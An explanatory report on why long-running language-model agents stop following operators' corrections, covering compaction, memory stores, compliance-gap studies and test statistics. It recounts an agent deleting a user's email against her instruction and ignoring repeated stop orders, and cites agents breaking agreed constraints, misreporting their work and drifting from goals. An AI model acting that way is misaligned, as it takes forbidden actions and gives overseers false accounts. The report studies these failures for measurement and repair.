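# Keeping corrected policies stable in long-running language model agents

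## What does it mean for an agent to keep a correction?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a mail client, a code editor or a payment system, often for hours and with little supervision. A correction here means a message from the people who run the agent, telling it to behave differently from now on. It is meant to set a policy, which is a standing rule for a kind of case. The agent usually replies that it will comply, but that reply does not guarantee that it will still comply an hour or a month later.

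In a well-known case from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, pointed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at her real email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, but this time it started deleting without her approval. In the messages reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue asked what the agent was doing and, over the next three minutes, ordered it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the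 entire inbox, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of messages, and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that it remembered the instruction to delete nothing without approval and had "violated" it, as Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reported. The agent said it had now written the instruction into its memory as a hard rule and that "it won't happen again."

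Yue's own explanation was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the replacement of a long history with a short summary so that the agent can go on working, and that her instruction got lost in the process. She held this with some doubt. She had earlier gone through the agent's files deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and she wrote that she might have missed something. Her explanation also leaves the orders to stop unexplained, since she sent those while the deletion was under way. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model in time, or perhaps the model read them and carried on; the screenshots are compatible with both. (Researchers have since repeated the inbox case under controlled conditions.)

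There is also a puzzle here. If compaction had removed the instruction, how could the agent remember it?

### What the model reads

An agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In ordinary use, the model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text without changing its weights. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

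Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions, any stored notes, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model then produces either a message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A long job may take hundreds of model calls, and in each one the model has only its weights and the text in its context.

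A correction typed into the conversation is at first another line of text, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It affects the agent's next action because the harness includes it in the next call, and the effect lasts as long as the harness keeps including it. If the agent promises to do better, that promise is another line of the same kind. Developers can train a correction into the weights, but that is a separate operation that an ordinary conversation doesn't trigger.

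Two ordinary events can remove the line. One is the end of the session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines a session as the running log of everything that happened. The log is separate from the context window, so an event can be in the log without the model ever reading it again. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each new session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context window. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an incident from March 2026 in which Claude merged a change into the shared code without waiting for the automatic tests. Claude apologised when the software engineer Christopher Meiklejohn challenged it, but when he asked, it did not remember what had happened the last time it did this.

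Compaction replaces the whole transcript, including the user's messages, with a summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, calls it "lossy by design" and contrasts it with the milder technique of clearing old tool results, which removes bulky material the agent can fetch again and leaves the user's messages alone. The guide's demonstration agent reads review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, so it passes the default compaction threshold of 150,000 tokens after only four articles.

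OpenClaw works similarly. According to its current documentation, *Compaction*, the harness summarises older turns, keeps recent ones intact and leaves the full history on disk, so that compaction "only changes what the model sees on the next turn". By default, it does not notify the user. A short instruction from the start of a long job is at risk of being left out of the summary, because it is old and the summariser has to predict that one sentence will matter more than the thousands of lines after it. Anthropic warns developers about losing context in this way, "whose importance only becomes apparent later".

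This probably resolves the puzzle about Yue's agent. The original instruction was still on disk, and Yue's complaints had put the subject back into the conversation. Either would have been enough for the model to write that it remembered. The reply is evidence of what was in the context when the agent apologised, but very weak evidence of what was there when it deleted the mail.

The usual remedy for both kinds of loss is stored memory, which AAIF's *Agent memory* describes as information that persists beyond a single model call and that the agent can retrieve later. In practice this mostly means files. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says the model "only remembers what is written to files in the agent workspace". Claude Code has two such stores, one for instructions the user writes and one for notes the model writes for itself, partly based on the user's corrections.

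Deciding what goes into the files is difficult because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains, the model has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Writing everything down does not solve this problem. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's work, describes a test in which models played a Pokémon game. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges.

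Stored memory doesn't change the model's weights. It is a more reliable way to return text to the model's context, but the model may still not act on that text. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats both stores as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

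### The refund agent

An invented example makes the different failures easier to tell apart. A shop sells computer games and other software. Its agent answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds through a payment tool. One Monday the agent refunds a game that the customer has already opened, and the owner writes to it: "do not refund opened software; if the customer says it was faulty, ask me". The agent replies that it understands.

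The message contains an omission rule (do not refund) and a commission rule (ask the owner), and the second creates an exception to the first. Its scope is opened software and not, say, opened headphones. The owner, who wrote the message, has the standing to issue it as the agent's principal, the person or organisation entitled to set and change the agent's rules. The customers write most of what the agent reads, but they have no such standing.

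### From acknowledgement to compliance

For the owner to get what she asked for, the agent should acknowledge the correction, and something has to store it. When the agent acts, the text of the correction has to be in the context window, the model has to identify the case as one the correction covers, and the action has to follow the correction. Each of these steps can fail on its own.

Acknowledgement, the agent's statement that it has understood and accepted the correction, is the least informative of them. The agent produces it with the owner's message in front of it, when agreeing is easy. An acknowledgement can still reveal a misunderstanding. If the agent answers "Understood, no more refunds on software", it has already dropped both the word "opened" and the duty to ask. But an agent could comply perfectly without acknowledging anything, so this step is not strictly necessary.

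Suppose the agent's acknowledgement is accurate but nobody writes the rule down. On Tuesday a new session begins, and by ten o'clock the agent has refunded another opened game. Meiklejohn's account fits this pattern. Alternatively, the agent might write an incorrect note, such as "owner did not want Monday's order refunded", which mentions one customer's order but omits the rule. Bad notes can do lasting harm. 杨 describes how Claude, playing the same Pokémon game, recorded a building's position incorrectly and kept falling into the same trap until a background process checked the note against the log.

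Retention means that the correction is still in what the model reads when it acts, so a correct note saved on disk doesn't help if the model never reads it. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the model's own notes, whichever comes first, and the model opens the more detailed files when it judges that it needs them. The refund rule might sit in a file on returns that the agent never opens. Or it might exist only in the conversation and be lost on a busy Saturday, when compaction reduces two hundred customer chats to a page. By Yue's explanation, her case is a failure of retention.

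Recognition is harder to define. Suppose a customer writes that her son tried the game on his laptop and didn't like it. She never uses the word "opened", so the agent has to infer that the game was opened. Another customer has bought a download and activated the licence key. Even the owner might have to think about whether that counts as opened software, and if the agent gets it wrong, the rule's wording is partly to blame. For this reason, *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the scope, conditions and exceptions of each correction, and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning stays ambiguous.

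Finally, compliance means that the agent's action follows the correction in a case where it applies. An agent can meet all the other requirements and still fail to comply. Zhou and colleagues found coding agents that acknowledged a correction, retrieved it from memory or even repeated it in their plan, and then delivered work that violated it. Other agents recognised the user's preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues call this disconnect between having a preference available and complying with it the access–compliance gap. A natural measure of the gap is the share of cases in which the agent has the correction available but does not follow it. In the shop example, a customer threatens to leave a bad review, and the agent mentions the rule in its plan but still refunds the game as a one-time courtesy.

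The agent can also fail less visibly. Suppose the customer says the disc was scratched when it arrived, and the agent politely refuses the refund without asking the owner. The agent has kept the omission rule but broken the commission rule. An owner who only counts improper refunds will never notice this failure.

Most of the other failures look the same to the owner, who sees an opened game, a refund and an apology. To tell them apart, she needs a record of what was in the model's context when it called the payment tool. Without it, she may choose a repair that only works for a different failure. Sterner wording, for example, does nothing if the agent never saw the rule, and a better memory file does nothing for an agent that read the rule and set it aside. Asking the agent why it acted as it did is a poor substitute for the record, as Yue's exchange illustrates.

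### When the rule itself has changed

An agent can stop following an earlier correction without having failed to keep it. In April the owner may decide that customers can return opened software within fourteen days after all. This is supersession, where a new rule replaces the old one, and the agent would be wrong to keep refusing. The original rule might also have had an end date, such as the close of the January sales. Or the owner might write "refund this one, he's a regular", which is an override, an authorised departure from a rule that remains in force. The agent should still refuse the next customer, rather than treat the override as a repeal and start refunding everybody.

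Anyone counting how often agents relapse must therefore first check that the rule was still in force. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, makes a similar distinction between "expert nitpickers", who keep correcting the agent's output while their goal stays the same, and "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common type. Even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves most of the programming to the agent, they made up 36.7% of sessions, compared with 4.6% for mind changers. The labels describe whole sessions rather than individual rules, so they cannot show how many corrections were repeats, but they do suggest that shifting goals are a minor reason people keep correcting agents.

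How a changed rule is stored also matters. If the April rule is added to the same file as the January rule, the model reads both, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily. OpenClaw's developers have the agent rewrite the old entry instead, reasoning that models given several successive preferences tend to answer from an outdated one.

Zhou and colleagues' system deletes a stored requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, and it reminds the agent that the user's current instructions outrank learned rules. That reminder is sensible for a programmer working alone, who is both user and principal, but it would be dangerous in the shop, where the current user is a customer who wants his money back. The rule does not change just because he writes that the owner has agreed to an exception, and the agent can recognize this only if it tracks who said what. OpenClaw now labels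 each entry in its memory index with its origin, which separates what the owner typed in a trusted channel from what came from web pages or other people.

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with agencies that announce one rule and apply another, or that drop a rule without telling anyone. Its standards provide tests that an owner or experimenter can check against an agent's log, such as whether the agent applied the rule it announced, and whether it openly acknowledged and explained any departure from that rule.

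## How often do agents repeat behaviour they were corrected for?

Nobody has a good figure for how often deployed agents repeat behaviour they were corrected for. Logs of real work contain many relapses, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times a correction applied and the agent could have broken it, which logs rarely show.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, have the largest sample. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation, or kept marking tasks as done without approval, after developers had repeatedly told them not to. The 38% is a share of complaints, so it is little evidence of how many constraints the agents followed, and it excludes cases where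 developers fixed the problem without objecting. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes of objection per user message fell, but the share involving broken constraints rose, so agents seem to have improved faster at programming than at following instructions.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,550 code changes that agents had submitted to open-source projects. When a project gave constructive instructions about logging (what the software should record as it runs), the agents failed to comply 67% of the time. These were standing instructions rather than corrections of something the agent had already done.

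### The TellOnce diagnostic

*Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the TellOnce system (TRACE in an earlier version), comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers collected all the long coding-agent transcripts from about two months of one AI researcher's work, 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each. They extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with the behaviour that prompted it. Some of these will be first offences, so 142 is not the number of times the agents repeated corrected behaviour.

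Zhou and colleagues then turned 19 records into test tasks. They chose records whose preference appeared at least twice in the transcripts and whose task fit in a single prompt, and removed near-duplicates. They used the other 123 records to build the memory store and the rule library. The test prompts left out the preference itself, so an agent could learn it only from the rules or memories provided in a given condition. One author wrote 29 checks for the 19 tasks and another audited them. An agent passed a check only if its final reply or the files it left behind followed the preference. The researchers tested six models under five conditions.

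| Condition | What the agent had besides the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Nothing | 31.6% |
| Mem0 | Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and searches them | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules | Only the rules that bear on the task | 54.0% |
| All rules | The full list of 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Compiled rules | The applicable rules, each with a stated scope and a run-time check | 70.1% |

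The all-rules condition gives the cleanest estimate of the access–compliance gap because every rule was certainly in the context. The agents still failed 45% of the checks. Zhou and colleagues put more weight on the 57.5% failure rate with Mem0, but that figure combines failures to retrieve a preference with failures to follow it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what three retrieval systems, including Mem0, gave the model when it had to choose how to treat a user. Only 7 of 334 inputs contained a preference that applied. In the two cases they traced in detail, the preference was in the store but the search didn't return it.

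With no rules, and so no information about the user, agents still passed nearly a third of the checks. Listing the rules fixed about a third of the remaining failures, and compiled rules fixed a little over half. Results with all rules and with only the relevant rules differed by about two judgments out of 174, so there is no sign here that trimming a list of 29 rules helps.

This comparison can't show that enforcement produced the last 15 points, because the compiled condition changed several things at once. It split the rule into a condition for when it applies and an instruction for what to do. It also added a check that interrupted the agent, a message explaining what was wrong, and up to three further attempts. The rewritten rule may have produced much of the gain, and any agent told to look again three times might have caught some of its own mistakes. An experimenter could test these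 explanations by running the rewritten rules without the checks, and the plain list with three rounds of "check your work against the rules".

The 45% figure is not the chance that an agent will break a typical correction. It is probably too high because a preference had to come up twice to enter the sample, so a correction that worked the first time was unlikely to be included. But the tests could also understate the problem, since each was a self-contained task, without the long, cluttered sessions in which the original corrections went wrong. All the preferences also came from one researcher, who cares a great deal about leftover debug files, so they may not be typical.

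### Accepting feedback and applying it

The problem predates today's agents. *RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) tested seven chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model answered a question and then received an instruction chosen so that its first answer did not already satisfy it. GPT-4 judged whether the model had accepted the instruction. The model then answered either the original question again or a new one to which the instruction also applied, either immediately or after three unrelated exchanges.

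The email-writing task most closely resembles a workplace correction. A user might ask for a particular signature on a certain kind of email. GPT-4 accepted 98% of these instructions. It followed 81% when the user immediately repeated the same request, 70% on a new request, and 42% on a new request after three unrelated exchanges. Llama 2 13B accepted 82% and followed 2% after three unrelated exchanges.

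Models that accepted more corrections also complied more, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.92 depending on the task. The highest correlation was in question answering, where the corrections were deliberately false, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. ChatGPT accepted only 6.5% of these, which is not a fault given that they were false. Llama 2 13B apologised and agreed that DiCaprio was Syrian, but when asked again, it apologised for the mistake and said he was American.

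Yan and colleagues also tried repeating the relevant feedback just before the new question. In a harder version of the question-answering test, with several corrections, this raised Llama 2 13B's score from 32% to 72%. So at least for these older models, much of the failure depended on where the correction appeared in the text. The percentages are out of date, but the design is still useful because it scores a model's agreement with a correction separately from its later behaviour on a new case.

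### When nobody announces the change

Agents also continue old behaviour after it stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards and the experimenter changes the sorting rule without warning. In the main version, an agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others fail.

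Group A worked for the first 15 turns, then group B worked until turn 40. Ye then saved the session and resumed it in three branches, in which B continued, A returned, or C worked for the first time. After turn 65, the A and C branches each split three ways again. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times per model. Because the branches share a history, the branch in which B continued shows how often the agent would have failed without a change of group. The table gives the share of turns after the turn-40 split in which the agent completed the task.

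| Model | B keeps working | Back to A | C for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 looks best here, but it achieved this by calling several groups at once. When A came back, only about half its calls went to A, because it had added the new behaviour without dropping the old. That would comply with a commission rule but breach an omission rule on almost every turn.

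Ye therefore uses a stricter score as well. It takes the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a change and multiplies the shares together:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Φ is the chance that calls drawn at random, one from each period, all went to the right group. An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the right group after each of three changes scores 0.51.

No principal told these agents anything, so this is not a test of corrections. But Ye also added a written policy to the prompt, to reuse the tool that last succeeded and switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini mostly behaved as before, with MiMo's average going from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. No session was long enough to trigger compaction, so all four models had the policy and their full history in context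 throughout.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose the owner of the software shop wants to know whether Monday's correction about opened games has held. Asking the agent on Monday afternoon whether it may refund opened software would tell her almost nothing, because the agent would certainly give the right answer then.

A better test saves the agent's memory as it stood after the correction and runs every trial from a fresh copy. Otherwise the agent can learn from complaints made in earlier trials. Li and colleagues do this with four simulated users whose preferences emerge over 99 sessions. They start each trial from a saved state, give the agent its memory but none of the earlier conversations, and discard whatever it writes. They run every trial three times, since the same agent can behave differently on the same input. Leaving out the earlier conversations is right for a test of stored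 memory, but a test of whether the agent keeps following a correction within one long session would keep the conversation, as Ye did.

Tests of whether a correction has lasted should use new cases, because an agent that refuses a refund to the same customer who prompted the correction may only have remembered that customer. In their later experiments, Zhou and colleagues used each scenario for either learning or testing, but not both, so that no agent learned from the start of a job and was then tested on the end of it.

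The new cases should also include some that fall outside the rule, such as sealed games and opened headphones. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every refund gets a perfect score. Such overreach is common. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, agents with file-based memory applied a work preference to personal life, or the reverse, in 27% of the pairs where the two should have differed.

The prompt must not contain the correction, and neither the simulated customer nor the experimenter should remind the agent of it. If the remedy under test includes reminders, as run-time checks do, they count as part of the method, and the comparison group should get as many chances to revise. Information can also leak in subtle ways. Li and colleagues based their simulated users on television characters, and a model that knew who the characters were guessed 53% of their preferences correctly, against 45%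 by chance. Disguising names and places reduced its score to 46%.

The payment tool's record is the deciding evidence. In one condition, Li and colleagues told the agent the user's preference directly. For the five preferences that agents found hardest, they selected the right setting 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed it well. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". Agents' reports on their own work are no more reliable. Of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, 23% involved an agent misreporting what it had done, and more than a quarter of those also involved a broken constraint.

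The violation rate also depends on the denominator. In their later experiments, Zhou and colleagues divide violations by all the questions in the benchmark, including those to which no preference applied. If a rule applies to 20 questions in 100 and the agent breaks it every time, the violation rate by this method is 20%. Those rates therefore cannot be compared with the 45% from the diagnostic. For the shop, the right denominator is the number of customers who asked for a refund on opened software.

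### From one case to a hundred

An agent that follows a rule in 98% of applicable cases sounds reliable. If each case is independent, the chance of getting through n cases without a breach is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So the agent gets through a hundred cases without a breach about 13% of the time, and a breach becomes more likely than not by the 35th case. To have a 95% chance of no breaches in a hundred cases, it would need to comply 99.95% of the time, or breach about once in 2,000 cases. At the all-rules condition's 55% compliance rate, it would get through five cases without a breach only about 5% of the time.

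The same calculation shows the limits of testing. If the true breach rate were 5%, the chance of the owner seeing no breach in 60 trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 60 clean trials therefore rule out only breach rates of about 5% or more. The lowest rate that a clean run can rule out is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a 2% rate takes about 150 clean trials, and ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 takes about 6,000. A perfect score on 29 checks would still be compatible with a breach rate of just under 10%.

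All of this assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Failures therefore cluster, though perhaps only because some projects are harder than others. Within a session the clustering can be much stronger. Ye found that MiMo and Gemini called exactly the same set of tool groups on every turn in 66% of the periods after a change. DeepSeek tended to settle early on one group and keep using it, so some runs were almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong.

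Two fleets of a hundred refund agents can both have 98% compliance but very different patterns of breaches. In the first, every agent has a 2% chance of breaking the rule on each case. In the second, 98 agents have the rule in memory and always follow it, while two never stored it and always break it. After a hundred cases per agent, both fleets have made about 200 improper refunds, but about 87 agents in the first fleet have broken the rule at least once, compared with two in the second. An owner who tests a single agent from the second fleet will very probably see a clean record, however many trials she runs, and learn nothing about the two agents that always break the rule.

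Clustering therefore makes long clean runs both more common and weaker as evidence. Statisticians roughly correct for it by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. With a correlation of 0.5, sixty trials in six sessions of ten give about as much information as eleven independent trials, and eleven clean trials are still consistent with a breach rate as high as about 24%.

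Repeating one customer's message 60 times has the same weakness, since all the trials share whatever is easy or hard about that message. Using real customers adds another problem, because a customer who discovers a phrase that gets a refund may tell others. The breach rate can also change partway through a job, for instance when compaction removes the rule. Spreading the trials over many sessions and many kinds of customer is better, as is treating the session as the unit when calculating the uncertainty. Ye similarly resamples whole trees of branched sessions instead of single turns, which leaves 16 units per model in the main experiment.

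## Why does agreeing to a correction not bind what the agent does later?

Suppose the refund agent has served forty customers in a single session, and its context still contains the owner's correction and the agent's reply that it understands. A customer asks for his money back on an opened game, and the agent refunds him anyway. Since the correction is still in the context, the cause must lie in how the model gets from that text to an action.

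A language model predicts what comes next, and the most likely reply to a correction is agreement, such as "understood", because people usually agree when they are corrected. If the agent is serving customers, its action forty customers later is a separate prediction from a much longer context. The earlier "understood" is one line of that context and can influence the action, but nothing in the model checks later actions against it.

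An owner can therefore infer very little from an agent's agreement. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge rated from 1 to 5 how strongly agents committed to a policy before a test, and every run of every model scored at least 4. Under pressure, the agents then broke the policy in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked agents to read fifty files individually but also gave them a tool that processed files in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and then ignored it every time. So agents gave much the same assurance whether they went on to comply about 95% of the time or never.

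A decision stated immediately before an action predicts that action much more reliably than an earlier agreement does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with what they then did. When a program searched the agents' free text for the decision, the result differed from the action in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another, often because the program had picked up options that the model mentioned and then rejected. When the agents had to put their decision after an explicit label, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Since agents nearly always do what they have just decided to do, the failure usually happens earlier, when a rule they agreed to some time ago doesn't shape the new decision.

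### Habits from training

Training gives a model default ways of working, and following a correction usually means departing from one of them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 written project instructions against the changes that coding agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the results split sharply between instructions that agents always followed and instructions they never followed. A plausible explanation is that agents followed the instructions that matched their defaults and ignored the rest, but the study did not test causes.

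Shin's more specific explanation is that developers train models partly by rewarding text that people prefer, and the people judging a reply may not see which tools the model called. In Shin's tests, agents told to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time, while agents told to mask personal data before analysing it did so 4% of the time. Giving reasons makes a reply look better, but the reply doesn't show whether the agent masked the data first. The explanation fits these results, but Shin did not vary the reward used to train the models, so it remains a hypothesis.

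Shin also presents a proof that such training inevitably produces a gap between words and actions, but the proof shows only that the training doesn't rule one out. If the reward ignores behaviour, a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one can earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The model may still behave well, as the 97% result shows. The proof also assumes that developers don't train agents on the results of their actions, such as whether a program passes its tests, but they commonly do.

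### The agent's own earlier conduct

Models tend to continue patterns in their context, including patterns they created. If the agent refunded thirty opened games before the owner corrected it, the context contains thirty examples of the old behaviour and one sentence correcting it. This explanation has the best support of any in this section, because researchers have edited agents' histories and seen the behaviour change.

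In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. But on tasks graded pass or fail, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these results would probably have changed even if the model had been rerun with its earlier replies intact. Scores for calling tools rose by 0.22, while scores for writing code fell by 0.13, perhaps because writing code requires seeing the earlier draft.

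In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so shortening the history did not explain the gain.

Other studies support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models keep to their earlier reasoning even after a user explicitly corrects it, and traced 70% to 90% of errors in long conversations to previous replies. However, GPT-4o classified the causes of those errors. The sample also included only problems that the tested model could usually solve when given all the facts at once, so most of the errors were bound to come from something in the conversation.

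Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, cleared the history whenever twelve rounds had built up, keeping only the latest round. Qwen3-8B's average score over eight kinds of task rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.6 to 71.1. Clearing removes old tool results and user messages along with the agent's replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. Clearing would also delete the owner's correction unless the harness put it back.

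### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a history of goal drift can make an agent drift when it would otherwise keep to its goal. In the simulation, an agent manages an investment fund with a fixed goal, such as maximising profit, while stakeholders send messages urging it towards an opposing one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score is the share of the fund's money in stocks that conflict with the goal, with uninvested money counted at half weight.

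When working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift from the goal. The researchers then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

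Several models identified the right goal and still failed to reach it. When the goal switched partway through, they put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. A model that takes over the history also takes over the portfolio, so part of the measured drift is a failure to undo someone else's decisions, which makes the result a little less alarming. The refund agent, by contrast, could comply from now on without reversing any old refunds. Unclear instructions also contributed to the drift. GPT-5-mini reliably kept to the goal only when its prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

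In the test closest to a correction, each agent built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models switched. The researchers sent no message announcing the change, so these agents had less warning than a corrected agent would. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, most models recovered from inherited drift.

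Even a history of correct decisions can mislead an agent when the next case differs, which matters for precedent logs.

### Do prohibitions decay?

As a session grows, the correction becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether this makes models follow rules less reliably, using 4,416 trials with 12 models. At turn 2, an agent investigating a software fault read and acknowledged a file of eight formatting rules. Three were commission rules, which require something, and five were omission rules, which forbid something. At a later turn, between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

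The experiment had three arms. The first left the conversation unaltered, the second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools (about 10,000 tokens in total), and the third added neutral padding of roughly similar length. Gamage ran the third arm on only two models.

Without added text, 73% of Mistral Large 3's reports avoided bullet points at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Each of the three required elements appeared in at least 93% of reports throughout. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as context accumulates but keep following requirements. The rule-by-rule results for four models support a narrower claim. The table gives the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, without added text.

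| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
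| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decline in compliance comes from the prohibition on bullet points. Excluding Gemma, compliance fell by seven points or less in ten of the fifteen pairings of a model with a prohibition. Gemma's compliance barely fell, for reasons nobody has established. Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen omitted the audit tag from more than half its reports at every conversation depth, while Nemotron got better at following all three requirements as the conversation went on.

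Perhaps a prohibition decays when it forbids something that the model does habitually and that the task makes more likely. A long incident report is much more likely to lead to bullet points than to the word "however". Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by pairing the ban on bullet points with the rule to include the incident number, treating the two as equally hard. That is a judgement, and copying a number into a report seems much easier than writing a long report without bullets.

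All eight rules are formatting rules, which stand in for the policies operators care about. Gamage chose them because a program can check them exactly, and leaves open whether compliance with a rule such as "do not refund opened software" would decline at the same rate.

### The attention hypothesis

Gamage's explanation is attention dilution. Attention is how a model weights earlier tokens when it produces a new one. The weights add up to 1, so the average weight on each token falls as the text grows. On this account, the model follows a prohibition less reliably over time because it has to suppress a habit in every reply, using a rule that gets less and less weight. It keeps following a requirement because it can copy the required phrase from its own recent replies.

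The evidence is mixed on whether the volume of text causes failure. In a regression on 4,004 trials, the number of tokens predicted failure but the number of turns did not. However, in the two models that received neutral text as padding, the padding produced 38% of the effect of the tool descriptions in one model and none of it in the other. Gamage therefore denies in the conference abstract that token volume alone drives the effect.

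Mistral's results also fit badly with the idea that the amount of text alone explains the drop in compliance. The extra 10,000 tokens lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them.

Gamage could not observe attention directly and calls the account a hypothesis. A rival explanation is that once one reply contains a bullet point, later replies copy it, whereas a reply that obeys the prohibition contains nothing to copy. Gamage's design can't distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could do so by replacing the agent's earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones and checking whether the rule still failed.

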